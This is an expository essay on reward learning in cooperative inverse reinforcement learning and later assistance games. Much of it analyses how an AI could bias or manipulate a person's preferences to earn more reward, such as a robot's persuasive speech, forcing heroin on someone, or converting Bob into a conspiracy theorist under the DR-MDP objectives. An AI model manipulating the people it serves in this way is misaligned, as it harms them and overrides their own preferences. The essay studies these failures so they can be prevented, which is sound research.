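CIRL does not allow this function. R can depend only on the current state, the two current actions and the parameter, but I′ depends on the first turn, which the state in Armstrong's set-up does not record. In general, no parameter in Θ fits the owner's policy.

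A robot that takes its reward from the owner's later behaviour anyway chooses that reward with its first action, and will give the speech if it expects more reward from washing than from cooking. By the 2020 definitions, Armstrong's set-up already seems rich enough to include influence without bias, though he says it would need some enriching. Suppose θ and θ′ are independent, and each is equally likely to be "cook" or "wash". The expected reward function is the same with or without the speech, but whenever θ and θ′ differ, the speech determines which job the owner pursues. The four combinations correspond to the child's four environments when its parents' answers are unrelated.

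If rewards can depend on complete histories, as they do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the compound function can have its own parameter, θ″. The robot can then treat the owner as a rational player who knew θ″ from the start and is now revealing it. Formally, the robot is only learning and cannot bias the result.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* argues that this reading is false, because the owner knows θ and not θ″. The reading also doesn't change the robot's behavior. The robot still gives or withholds the speech depending on which job it expects to earn more, so in practice it still chooses the job.

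The remaining objection is that the owner's behaviour does not pin down θ″. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. The owner's policy therefore also fits

I′ · (a · R(θ′) + b) + (1 − I′) · (c · R(θ) + d)

for any positive a and c and any b and d. Suppose the robot can earn 10 by washing and 6 by cooking. It gives the speech. But if b is −5, washing earns only 5 and the robot stays silent. The owner's policy is the same in both versions, so whether the robot manipulates its owner depends on which version its prior favours.

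### Making the two rewards equally easy

Armstrong suggests that a designer could use this freedom. If b is −4, both jobs earn 6, so the robot gains nothing by steering the owner towards either. He compares this to methods that make an agent indifferent to which reward function it ends up with.

Scaling the rewards removes the robot's incentive to push the owner in one direction, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid influencing the owner. If the speech also saved a turn, the robot would give it. And if the robot found out before speaking that the oven was broken, cooking would earn less than 6 and the rewards would no longer be balanced.

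Armstrong worries that the robot must first recognise which rewards are compound. He compares this to a puzzle about the invented words "grue" and "bleen". Something is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards, and bleen if it is the reverse. Both words sound artificial, but a person who grew up with them would have to mention the date to define "green".

| Parameter | What it rewards after the speech | What it rewards without the speech |
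|---|---|---|
| θ | Cooking | Cooking |
| θ′ | Washing | Washing |
| θ″ | Washing | Cooking |
| θ‴ | Cooking | Washing |

Defining θ″ in terms of θ and θ′ requires mentioning the speech. Defining θ in terms of θ″ and θ‴ does too, since θ matches θ‴ if the robot speaks and θ″ if it stays silent. The algebra therefore doesn't show which parameters are basic. A preference for simple rewards might, but Armstrong doubts it, because a robot that forcibly injects someone with heroin could model the person as a maximiser of opioid-receptor stimulation, which is far simpler than an actual human being.

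Some compound rewards are also ordinary. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, as *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out. A patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it, and a robot that maximised this reward would try to obtain consent. A rule against all compound rewards would exclude wishes that a good assistant should respect.

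The human also acts on the first turn, and the compound policy does not specify that action. The owner could use it to announce that they want dinner, whatever they may say later. A robot that expected the announcement and believed it would see no point in the speech. Armstrong notes that this works only if the human knows about the possible manipulation and has enough bandwidth to express a preference between θ and θ′.

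### Whether a sensible robot would do this

Armstrong's 2016 post had already claimed that a CIRL robot would force people to confirm whichever reward was easiest to maximise. In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that one would "have to really stretch" to write down an implementation with this problem. Suppose a robot could easily make someone say they want to die, and wrongly believes that people always report their wishes correctly. If it would take the statement as evidence, it must be unaware of its own effect on what people say, so it has no reason to try to produce the statement. Christiano thought the manipulation could arise only if the designer dictated how the robot updates instead of giving it a model of the person, or used a model in which the robot's actions change the person's preferences. He thought that nobody would do either.

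Jessica Taylor illustrated the point with numbers. A robot believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make it worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. It also believes that people correctly report whether they like heroin 80% of the time, drugged or not. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and doesn't make the person's answer more informative, so the robot doesn't give it.

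Taylor then tried to reconstruct the agent Armstrong had in mind. This agent uses one model to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it, while the second still treats the answer as 80% reliable. The answer would raise the probability of liking heroin from 40% to 8/11, so the agent would value giving the drug at 5 × (8/11 − 3/11), or about 2.3, and would give it. Taylor objected that this design was inconsistent with the work on CIRL and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended it.

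Armstrong denied that the two models had to conflict. Suppose the robot assumes that people always act optimally, and predicts that they will take more heroin if it forces some on them but will otherwise take none. Both are true of a person who likes heroin only if someone forces it on them. This is the compound reward again, and it answers Taylor's objection, but the robot has learnt something false and dreadful. It is still not biased in the formal sense, because it is not pushing its estimate in any direction.

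Christiano also conceded that it is very hard to specify how behaviour depends on preferences, and doubted that anyone would manage it. He thought critics of CIRL should attack that step directly. Armstrong called CIRL a decent step forward, though smaller than its inventors believed.

By 2020 the two sides were close to agreement. Armstrong argued in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that Bayesian reasoning can make matters worse. A cruder robot could ignore anything people say after someone has forced a drug on them. A Bayesian robot that assumes people know their own reward has to find a reward function that explains their request for more of the drug, even if it has only predicted that request. Shah replied that he had never claimed cooperative games were automatically safe, and agreed that updating as if humans were rational would be strange and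 probably unsafe. He claimed only that the best policy for a game does not rig the learning relative to that game's own prior. Armstrong accepted this when the robot is learning about something it truly cannot influence, but warned that many learning rules only appear to meet that condition. For example, a robot that starts with even odds on cake and death and then believes whatever its programmer says appears to be updating a prior, but it can rig the answer completely.

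Even a robot with no motive to manipulate can act on a preference the human doesn't have. *CIRL Wireheading* describes a world with two states, in one of which the robot's sensors are faulty. The human supervisor tries to leave the faulty state, but the robot sees an attempt to stay. It concludes that the supervisor prefers that state and always chooses to stay from then on. CIRL rules this out by assuming that each player sees the other's actions correctly. The post's author agreed with a commenter that one could model a human under the influence of drugs or propaganda in much the same way.

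### How serious the omission is

One reader of *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* accepted Armstrong's criticisms but considered the failings pretty minor. The reader asked how anyone could expect an AI to figure out what a person wants if that person is irrational or can't figure it out themselves, and whether any other scheme coped better. Armstrong later answered that he saw the issue as a fundamental problem, and pointed to his own research on constructing a person's preferences. The reader's argument suits an undecided owner better than the owner in Armstrong's example, who clearly wants dinner until the robot speaks.

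Researchers have since relaxed both assumptions that Armstrong criticised. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve the game that no longer requires a rational human, although the human still knows θ. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described later work led by Lawrence Chan in which the human learns θ by experience. For example, a visitor from a place without tea or coffee has to try both to find out which they prefer, so the robot should not assume that they like the first one they choose. These changes make the human more realistic, but the human still discovers a preference that the robot did not create.

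Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case for a wider class of games, and described its treatment of θ as "wrong but perhaps useful". If θ is a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be constant, but the person is unlikely to know it from the start. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, people plausibly know it and act on it, but the assumption that it never changes is wrong.

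Another reader of the 2018 post attributed the difficulty to the state. Both players see it, and the robot doesn't know θ, so the state cannot include what is going on in the human's mind. The reader proposed adding a second state, hidden from the robot, and a transition function that would let actions change it. On this view, CIRL as it stands may be unable to represent manipulation, but a richer model could fix that. Later models add a human state that the robot can change. With such a state, the speech would appear in the game as a change in the owner, but the designer would still have to decide whether the robot should cook or wash.

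## Extending the game so that preferences can be shifted

Armstrong says in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that his set-up would need to be enriched to allow influence without bias, but he doesn't say what is missing. The speech about the floors already leaves the expected reward function unchanged if θ and θ′ are equally likely to be "cook". This holds when θ and θ′ are independent and each has even odds, and also when θ has even odds and θ′ is always its opposite.

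The robot has no reason to give the speech. Suppose washing earns 10 and cooking earns 6, and the robot needs equally long to work out its job whether or not it speaks. It then expects (10 + 6)/2 = 8 either way. One reading of Armstrong's remark is that the set-up needs some gain from switching, though he doesn't offer this reading himself. For example, the speech might let the robot know its job sooner, which was why the household robot with the switch tossed a coin.

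### A game with four opening moves

The small game below is an illustration that does not come from Armstrong or from the papers on CIRL. It adds only what his set-up needs to provide that gain.

An owner has either reward A, which favours cooking, or reward B, which favours washing. Each is equally likely at the start, and only the owner knows which it is. The robot makes one opening move, which may change the owner's reward, and then does one job. The designer sets the robot's target as either the owner's original reward or the one after the opening move. The robot earns 10 if the job matches the target and 0 if not.

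| Opening move | What happens to the owner's reward | What the robot finds out | Value if the target is the later reward | Value if the target is the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask (costs 2) | It stays the same | The owner's honest answer | 8 | 8 |
| Redraw | The robot tosses a coin and talks the owner into the job it picks | The coin's result | 10 | 5 |
| Swap | The robot turns the owner against whatever they wanted, so A becomes B and B becomes A | Nothing | 5 | 5 |
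| Push | The robot talks the owner into A | The later reward is A | 10 | 5 |

If the robot asks, the original and later rewards are the same, so it learns both and earns 10 − 2 = 8. After a redraw or a push, it knows the later reward but has learnt nothing about the original, so its guess at the original is right half the time. After a swap, it has to guess the reward whether it serves the original or the later one.

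If a robot serves the later reward, its learning process is biased, because pushing raises the probability of A from ½ to 1. Without the push, the other three moves all leave that probability at ½, and nothing the robot does afterwards changes the reward. The expected reward function is then ½A + ½B under every policy, so the process is unbiased, or "unriggable" in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues.

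The learning process is still influenceable. An environment here consists of the original reward and the way the coin would land, which makes four equally likely combinations. In one of them, the original reward is A and the coin would pick B. If the robot asks, it hears "A" and becomes certain of A. If it redraws, it sees the coin pick B and becomes certain of B. No rule η can fix the reward by the environment, because it would have to select both A and B in this one.

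Removing the bias therefore eliminates the push but leaves the redraw, which is worth 10, while asking is worth 8. Reducing the penalty for asking wouldn't help much, since the redraw is worth more whenever the penalty is above zero. Judged by the original reward, the robot's choice is worth 5, while asking would have been worth 8. A robot that maximizes the original reward will ask as long as the penalty is less than 5. Its learning process is uninfluenceable, because η can return the original reward.

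Suppose a robot that serves the later reward can only ask or swap. It is certain of the reward after asking and gives even odds after swapping, and an η that returns the original reward matches both results. The process therefore counts as uninfluenceable, even though a swap reverses what the owner wants. This is because the definition covers only the robot's conclusions about the reward, and a swap leaves the robot as unsure as before. If the owner announced their new wish straight after the swap, the swap would be worth 10 and no η would match.

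### What the extension needed

CIRL has none of the first three items below, and the fourth has to do more work than it does in CIRL.

- A human state that can change. In CIRL, θ is constant, so there is nothing to redraw.
- Transitions that act on this state. A reward that drifts by itself would not be enough, because the robot's move has to make a difference to it.
- A stated target. With one constant θ the question doesn't arise, but here the two possible targets put different values on redrawing and pushing.
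- A signal that tells the robot something about the target, at some cost or delay. If the robot couldn't see how the coin landed, redrawing would be worth 5 and it would ask.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides the first two. Its model is the dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, in which θ stands for the person's whole cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action.

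The DR-MDP leaves the choice of target to the designer, and Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the state of the world would not settle it. In the DR-MDP's definition, only the AI has actions, and there are no observations and no prior over θ. The extended game would still need to take from CIRL a person who can teach the robot and a robot that has to infer what the person wants.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) presents a robotics model with a third target. The robot can influence the human's parameter, θ_H, and plans using what it has inferred about how the human learns. In one of the simulations, the human's reward follows their current preferences, while the robot's reward depends on a separate, fixed parameter, θ*, so steering the person towards θ* counts as assistance. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the human's reward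 could also be seen as static, with only their subgoals changing. Under that interpretation, the robot would change how people pursue what they want instead of changing what they want, even though everyone's behaviour would be the same.

### A person who is still learning what they like

Other extensions keep the reward constant and change what the person knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows θ. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several arms without knowing how well each one pays. In the assistive version, θ describes the payouts. It is drawn at random once, at the start, and neither player sees it. On each round the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm the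 robot pulled and what it paid, but the robot never sees the payout.

To plan well, the robot has to track both θ and the human's internal state, which covers what the human has learnt so far. This internal state is close to the hidden human state that a reader of Armstrong's post asked for. The robot can change it because the robot decides what the human gets to try. In Chan and colleagues' example, a robot helping someone organise a desk can show them an arrangement that improves their posture and that they would never have tried alone.

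A robot that wrongly assumes a person already knows what they like can do harm without any motive to manipulate. Suppose the robot pulls whichever arm the person has suggested most often. This works if the person knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests another at random, but it can fail if they are still learning. For example, one arm might give a known reward while the other is better on average but gives a low reward the first time. The person goes back to suggesting the familiar arm, the robot follows those suggestions, and neither tries the better arm again.

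Chan and colleagues measured how a robot's assumptions about the human affect total reward, using simulations with four arms and 50 rounds in which each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. One simulated human usually picked the arm with the best record so far and otherwise picked at random. A robot with the right model of this strategy raised total reward by 2.13 compared with the human acting alone. A robot trained on the assumption that the human already knew θ lowered it by 3.95.

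The quality of the signal also mattered more than the person's skill. A human who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats the last arm if it gave a reward and switches at random if it didn't. Without help, this human keeps pulling bad arms in a fixed share of the rounds, however long the game lasts. But each suggestion reveals whether the last pull was rewarded, so in theory a robot can use these suggestions to play optimally. In the simulations, the human and robot together earned 3.5 less on average than they would have by always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best strategy without assistance.

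In a variant, the robot goes first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. The trained robots first tried all the arms so that the human could form an opinion, then let the human choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm they judged best. This deliberately influences what the human believes about their own preferences. It does no harm here because the score depends on the real θ, so misleading the human would only spoil the robot's evidence.

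That protection comes from how the robot is scored. If the designer instead scored the robot by whether its last choices matched what the human thought best at the time, the robot could do well by never showing the human the alternatives. The simulated humans also followed simple fixed strategies, which Chan and colleagues call a significant limitation. Several of the robots made things worse when they had the wrong model of how the human learns, and nobody has a correct model of how real people learn.

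### A person who sees only part of the world

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) again assumes that the human knows θ, but no longer assumes that they can fully observe the world. The assistant may know things the human doesn't, and some of its actions change what the human observes. An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information.

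An assistant that fully shares the human's goals may still have reasons to interfere, for example to find out what the human wants. In an example from the paper, someone has to choose one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine has fast graphics processors or fast ordinary ones, and only a little about who made the chip. Both available machines are of the ordinary kind, so if the assistant described them honestly, her choice would reveal only the weak preference. The assistant instead makes one of them look like a graphics machine. It learns her strong preference from her choice and uses it to schedule her later jobs.

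Because θ is constant, a false display here reveals an existing preference rather than creating one, so this is ordinary learning by the 2020 definitions. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without interference exists if both sides can send each other unlimited messages. They add that, in practice, communication from the assistant to the human takes time and effort, and the two may not understand each other.

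Another reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must pick one of two settings for a command, where one is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error in which people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the better setting always looks worth 4, and the person earns about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they earn about 3.86, because they choose wrongly more often when the better setting is worth only 1. The assistant therefore gives them the summary.

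A human who knows the assistant's policy can work out the right probabilities for the state of the world even when the assistant interferes, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". This suggests a limit on some kinds of persuasion. Suppose the robot's speech is meant to make the owner want clean floors by claiming that they are filthy. An owner who knew that the robot says this whatever the floors look like would learn nothing from it and would still want dinner. But few people know an AI system's policy that well, and the argument doesn't cover drugs or flattery, which can work without a false claim.

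*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing a policy only if it doesn't increase the expected error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. In the game with four moves, this would forbid a redraw that relies on false claims about the floors, but it would permit one that relies on true and relevant reasons for whichever job the coin picked, and most choices have true reasons on both sides.

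### More recent assistance games

In several games published since then, the human still knows the objective. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the human's policy access to the state and θ. In a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human also takes account of what the robot currently believes about the objective.

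In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preferences, θ, can change every round. The human sees θ and acts, the assistant responds to the action, and both receive the same reward. However, the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. Under this condition, the two players can learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

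An appendix drops the condition and lets an adversary choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the assistant earns 1 by naming the right preference. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But the adversary can always find a preference that the players will get right at most half the time, so they earn at least 1/6 less per round on average than that pair would have, however long they play.

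This result assumes that an adversary picks whichever preference is hardest to guess, so it doesn't cover preferences that the assistant can influence. An assistant that pushes or redraws the preference makes it easier to guess. If the assistant could push its owner to A on every round and then serve A, it would exactly match the best policies in hindsight. This would count as perfect assistance under a performance measure that takes each round's preference as given.

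| Model | What the person knows or can come to believe | Can the reward change? | Can the robot change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | Knows θ and sees the whole state | No | No |
| Assistive bandit (Chan and colleagues) | Learns about θ from what the robot lets them try | No | No |
| Partially observable game (Emmons and colleagues) | Knows θ but may miss facts that the assistant hides | No | No |
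| Repeated game (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | Knows the θ of the current round | Yes | No |
| DR-MDP (Carroll and colleagues) | Beliefs, emotions and preferences can all change | Yes | Yes |

### Announcing which reward one endorses

Armstrong suggested that an owner who foresees manipulation could use their first action to say which reward they endorse. The players in CIRL move simultaneously, so the owner can do this before being affected by the robot's first move.

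In the game with four moves, it would not be enough for the owner to say "I want A". If the owner said so before the robot moved, and lost no reward by doing so, a robot that serves the later reward could earn 10 by leaving the owner alone and cooking, but it could still earn 10 by redrawing. It would no longer prefer to redraw, but it would have no reason to avoid it. If washing were slightly easier than cooking, the robot would talk the owner into washing.

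The useful announcement tells the robot which target to serve, as in "Serve what I want now, even if I ask for something else later." A robot that obeys this values a redraw at 5 and does not change the owner's reward. With two rewards and two possible targets, the owner needs four different messages to specify both. This is one way to understand Armstrong's condition that the human have enough bandwidth. If the owner's only possible first actions are to start cooking or start washing, they can show which job they want but not whether a later change of mind should count.

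Some versions of the game don't allow such comments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats assistance as a signalling game, with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. In its setting, which is taken from earlier work, each type of human can send only one message, a record of the choices that type makes. The human can therefore reveal preferences but can't say which of them to disregard.

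Both sides must also attach the same meaning to the message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their method for finding the best pair of policies assumes that one can program both players to follow a set plan, which is clearly infeasible with people. The designer also has to let the message set the robot's target. Otherwise the robot will treat the message as a report of what the person currently wants, which the robot may then change.

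An announcement could also favour the later reward. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that some users like the way a system's content changes their preferences, and that the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn the user's meta-preferences (their preferences about which preferences to have). *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) mentions people with racist or sexist instincts who wish they didn't have them. A robot that always served such a person's original reward would keep serving the instincts they want to lose. The owner in the game might likewise ask the robot to talk them into cooking more often.

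A weakness of relying on endorsement is that a robot that can change a preference may also be able to change the endorsement. After a persuasive speech, the owner may say that they want clean floors and are glad the robot convinced them. The endorsement is then another part of the human state that the robot can influence, and the designer has to decide whether the earlier or the later endorsement counts. An announcement before the first move avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of influence the owner thought of in time.

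## Which reward counts when a person's preferences change

Carroll and colleagues begin with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request was meant to decide which of her wishes should count, but she now rejects it, so the assistant has to side with either the earlier Alice or the later one. In a second version of the case, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction has learnt that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she becomes content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

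### The model and normative ambiguity

In the DR-MDP, the AI's actions can change both the state of the world and θ, the person's state of mind. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores a turn by the state s before it, the AI's action a and the state s′ after it. The function covers every possible turn, including those on which the person would have a different θ. Alice can therefore judge today how bad it would be for the AI to order her fast food next month, when she would enjoy it.

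A policy is best under θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ over all the turns. If one policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, a designer can use it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the model normatively ambiguous.

The main example is Bob, whom the AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next turn on, but he returns to his natural state after any turn on which the AI does nothing.

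| Bob's state of mind | Score if the AI exposes him | Score if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The best policy is never to expose Bob if we use his natural reward function, but to expose him on every turn if we use the conspiracy theorist's. No policy is best under both, so the model is normatively ambiguous. The next table gives the totals over three turns if Bob starts in his natural state.

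| Whose judgement counts | AI exposes Bob on every turn | AI never exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each turn | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If each turn is judged by Bob's state of mind at the time, constant exposure gives a total reward of 100H − 200 over H turns, and leaving him alone gives 10H. The AI therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist whenever its horizon, the number of turns it plans for, is longer than two. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for models with two reward functions, no randomness and an irreversible change. In these models, an AI with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the average reward per turn could then be higher than the best average without it. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but leaves others.

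An AI that judges every turn by Bob's initial reward function leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it draws him back in. This effect, called reward lock-in, may persist even if Bob is asked again from time to time what he wants, because the AI has kept him in a state where he will ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that maximises a client's initial reward may encourage unhealthy thought patterns that the client would later have questioned.

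Making θ part of the state of the world allows a single reward function to cover everything, but someone still has to choose its values. On the turn when the AI first exposes Bob, θ is "natural" before the action and "conspiracy theorist" after it, so the reward could be −100 or 100. Using the θ from the start of each turn means scoring that turn by Bob's preferences at the time, which is what led the AI to convert him. An ordinary decision process can represent any objective if its state includes the whole history, so this gives no reason to choose one over another.

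One objection is that −100 is too small, because if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty should grow with the number of turns he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores too, and the two would keep raising them forever to outweigh each other. Adding up scores from different moments also assumes that they share a common scale, which is disputed.

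### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Some of them use a baseline in which the AI always does nothing.

| Objective | What it maximises | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total over all turns, each judged by the person's θ on that turn | Changes that raise later scores by more than they cost | Converts Bob, and can go against every θ at once |
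| Final reward | The total, judged by the person's last θ | Changes that leave the person pleased with what happened | Ignores all earlier objections, and converts Bob even with a one-turn horizon |
| Initial reward | The total, judged by the person's first θ | Changes that serve the person's first goals, and efforts to prevent other changes | Locks in the first θ, and can leave the person unhappy for good |
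| Natural shifts reward | The total, each turn judged by the θs the person might have had by then without the AI, weighted by their probabilities | Changes that those θs favour | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of θs as it would be without the AI | None that alters those probabilities | Often allows only inaction |
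| Myopic reward | The next turn only, judged by the present θ | Changes that pay off at once, such as clickbait | Overlooks delayed harm and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | The total, judged by one θ that the designer picks | Whatever that θ favours | Requires the designer to know the right θ |
| ParetoUD | No single total: it looks for a policy that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as inaction, and that nobody can improve for one θ without making it worse for another | Changes to which no θ objects | Often allows only inaction |

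"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the requirement that no θ rate the policy below inaction.

An AI that maximises a fixed reward function may still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but the AI could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each turn at −10. An AI that maximises his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him one. The natural shifts objective leads to the same result, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition. Under real-time reward, its constrained version and ParetoUD, the AI leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prefer this outcome but present that preference as their own judgement, and someone who values achievement above contentment might disagree.

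Real-time reward does badly in another example. A person starts with a θ under which inaction earns 5 per turn and influence earns 0. Influence shifts them to a θ under which inaction earns 25 and influence earns 20, so they prefer inaction under both. Over three turns, inaction earns 15 in real-time reward. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI does that. But if all three turns are scored with the same θ, the AI's policy earns 10 less than inaction, with 5 instead of 15 under the first θ and 65 instead of 75 under the second. The child who accepted a penalty to ask its mother made the same kind of sacrifice.

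ParetoUD rules this out but allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but both future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may argue for either career. In Bob's case, the AI may only do nothing. The test covers every state of mind θ the AI could bring about, so a θ that only manipulation could produce can block help the person would otherwise welcome. The test also requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is missing for a news feed because any selection of articles influences the reader.

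Existing training methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks is close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is close to final reward, because the raters judge an answer after it has affected them. If a whole answer counts as a single turn, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues make these comparisons under simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell which θ a person has.

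They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. This does not prove that a ninth objective would fail. They are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

### Bias and influence under these objectives

In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the initial, privileged and natural shifts objectives correspond to uninfluenceable learning processes. The weight on each θ depends, respectively, on the person's starting point, the designer's choice or what would have happened without the AI, and the AI's policy cannot change any of these. But an uninfluenceable learning process does not stop an AI from influencing the person, so Derek still becomes a poet, just as Holtman's agent still drugs its teacher.

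Final and real-time reward both allow bias. By exposing Bob to conspiracy theories, the AI can replace his natural reward function with a conspiracy theorist's. The new function then judges later turns under real-time reward, and all turns under final reward.

The DR-MDP can only partly describe influence without bias. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person's reward if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of θs, compared with inaction. Suppose an owner with no plans for the evening would come to want dinner or clean floors with equal probability. A robot that tosses a coin and talks the owner into the result leaves those probabilities unchanged, so by this definition it has no influence. The model includes only the probabilities of each change, not what this particular owner would otherwise have wanted.

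The constrained objective uses the same comparison, so it can reward influence that it is supposed to exclude. For example (this case is not from the paper), suppose the oven is broken on half of all evenings, and the robot finds out just before the owner decides what they want. The robot scores 0 if the owner wants dinner and the oven is broken, and 1 otherwise. If it leaves the owner alone, its expected score is ¾. If it talks them into wanting dinner when the oven works and clean floors when it doesn't, it always scores 1.

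Each wish still comes up half the time, so the robot satisfies the constraint even though it chooses every wish. This would count as bias under the 2020 definition, because the robot can still change the expected reward function after it has learnt about the oven. The constraint applies only to the probabilities before then. A designer could fix this by requiring the same probabilities for each condition of the oven, but the coin toss would still satisfy the stricter constraint.

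ParetoUD leaves a similar gap in Taylor's case. It lets the AI break the tie between the two careers in any way, including by tossing a coin or choosing whichever career is easier to support.

### The same numbers with a different verdict

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, even for times when she is tired. These scores are the same as Bob's.

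Many people who would want the AI to leave Bob alone might want the trainer to nudge Diana, though others would find this paternalistic. A formula that uses only the mathematical structure of the model will treat the two cases alike, so it cannot satisfy anyone who thinks the AI should influence Diana but not Bob. Unlike the comparison of eight objectives, this argument applies to every such formula.

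Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, since a complete one would include any moral difference between taking up exercise and adopting a conspiracy theory. But they doubt that anyone could complete it in practice. A designer would get the scores by asking people or watching what they choose, and could easily end up with the same numbers for Bob and Diana.

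They also suggest letting a reward function score the change from one θ to another, so that Bob could object directly to becoming a conspiracy theorist. But the conspiracy theorist could give the same change a high score, so this has the same problem as asking people which preferences they endorse.

### Judging how the change came about

Another way to separate the cases is by how the person changed. Bob comes to want more conspiracy theories because the AI fed them to him, while Diana comes to want nudges after finding out how exercise makes her feel. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Her premises are that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are problematic and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect such changes.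 *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, makes the same case. By this standard, final reward is dangerous because it allows any change the person ends up endorsing, and initial reward is dangerous because lock-in prevents good changes as well as bad ones.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways preferences change. People's preferences change as they learn about the world and about what they enjoy, and as they reflect on what they value. People also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practising an art so that they can appreciate it better. Sometimes preferences drift, or adapt to what is available, which may happen under oppression or addiction.

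When somebody changes by learning or reflecting, an AI could aim for their informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought harder. This would help Bob if accurate information would change his mind. But drift, deliberate change and adaptation don't necessarily make a person better informed, so this standard doesn't determine whether the earlier or the later preference should count. An AI could instead average a person's preferences over time, but the designer would have to decide how much weight to give the past, present and future. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores what unites those moments.

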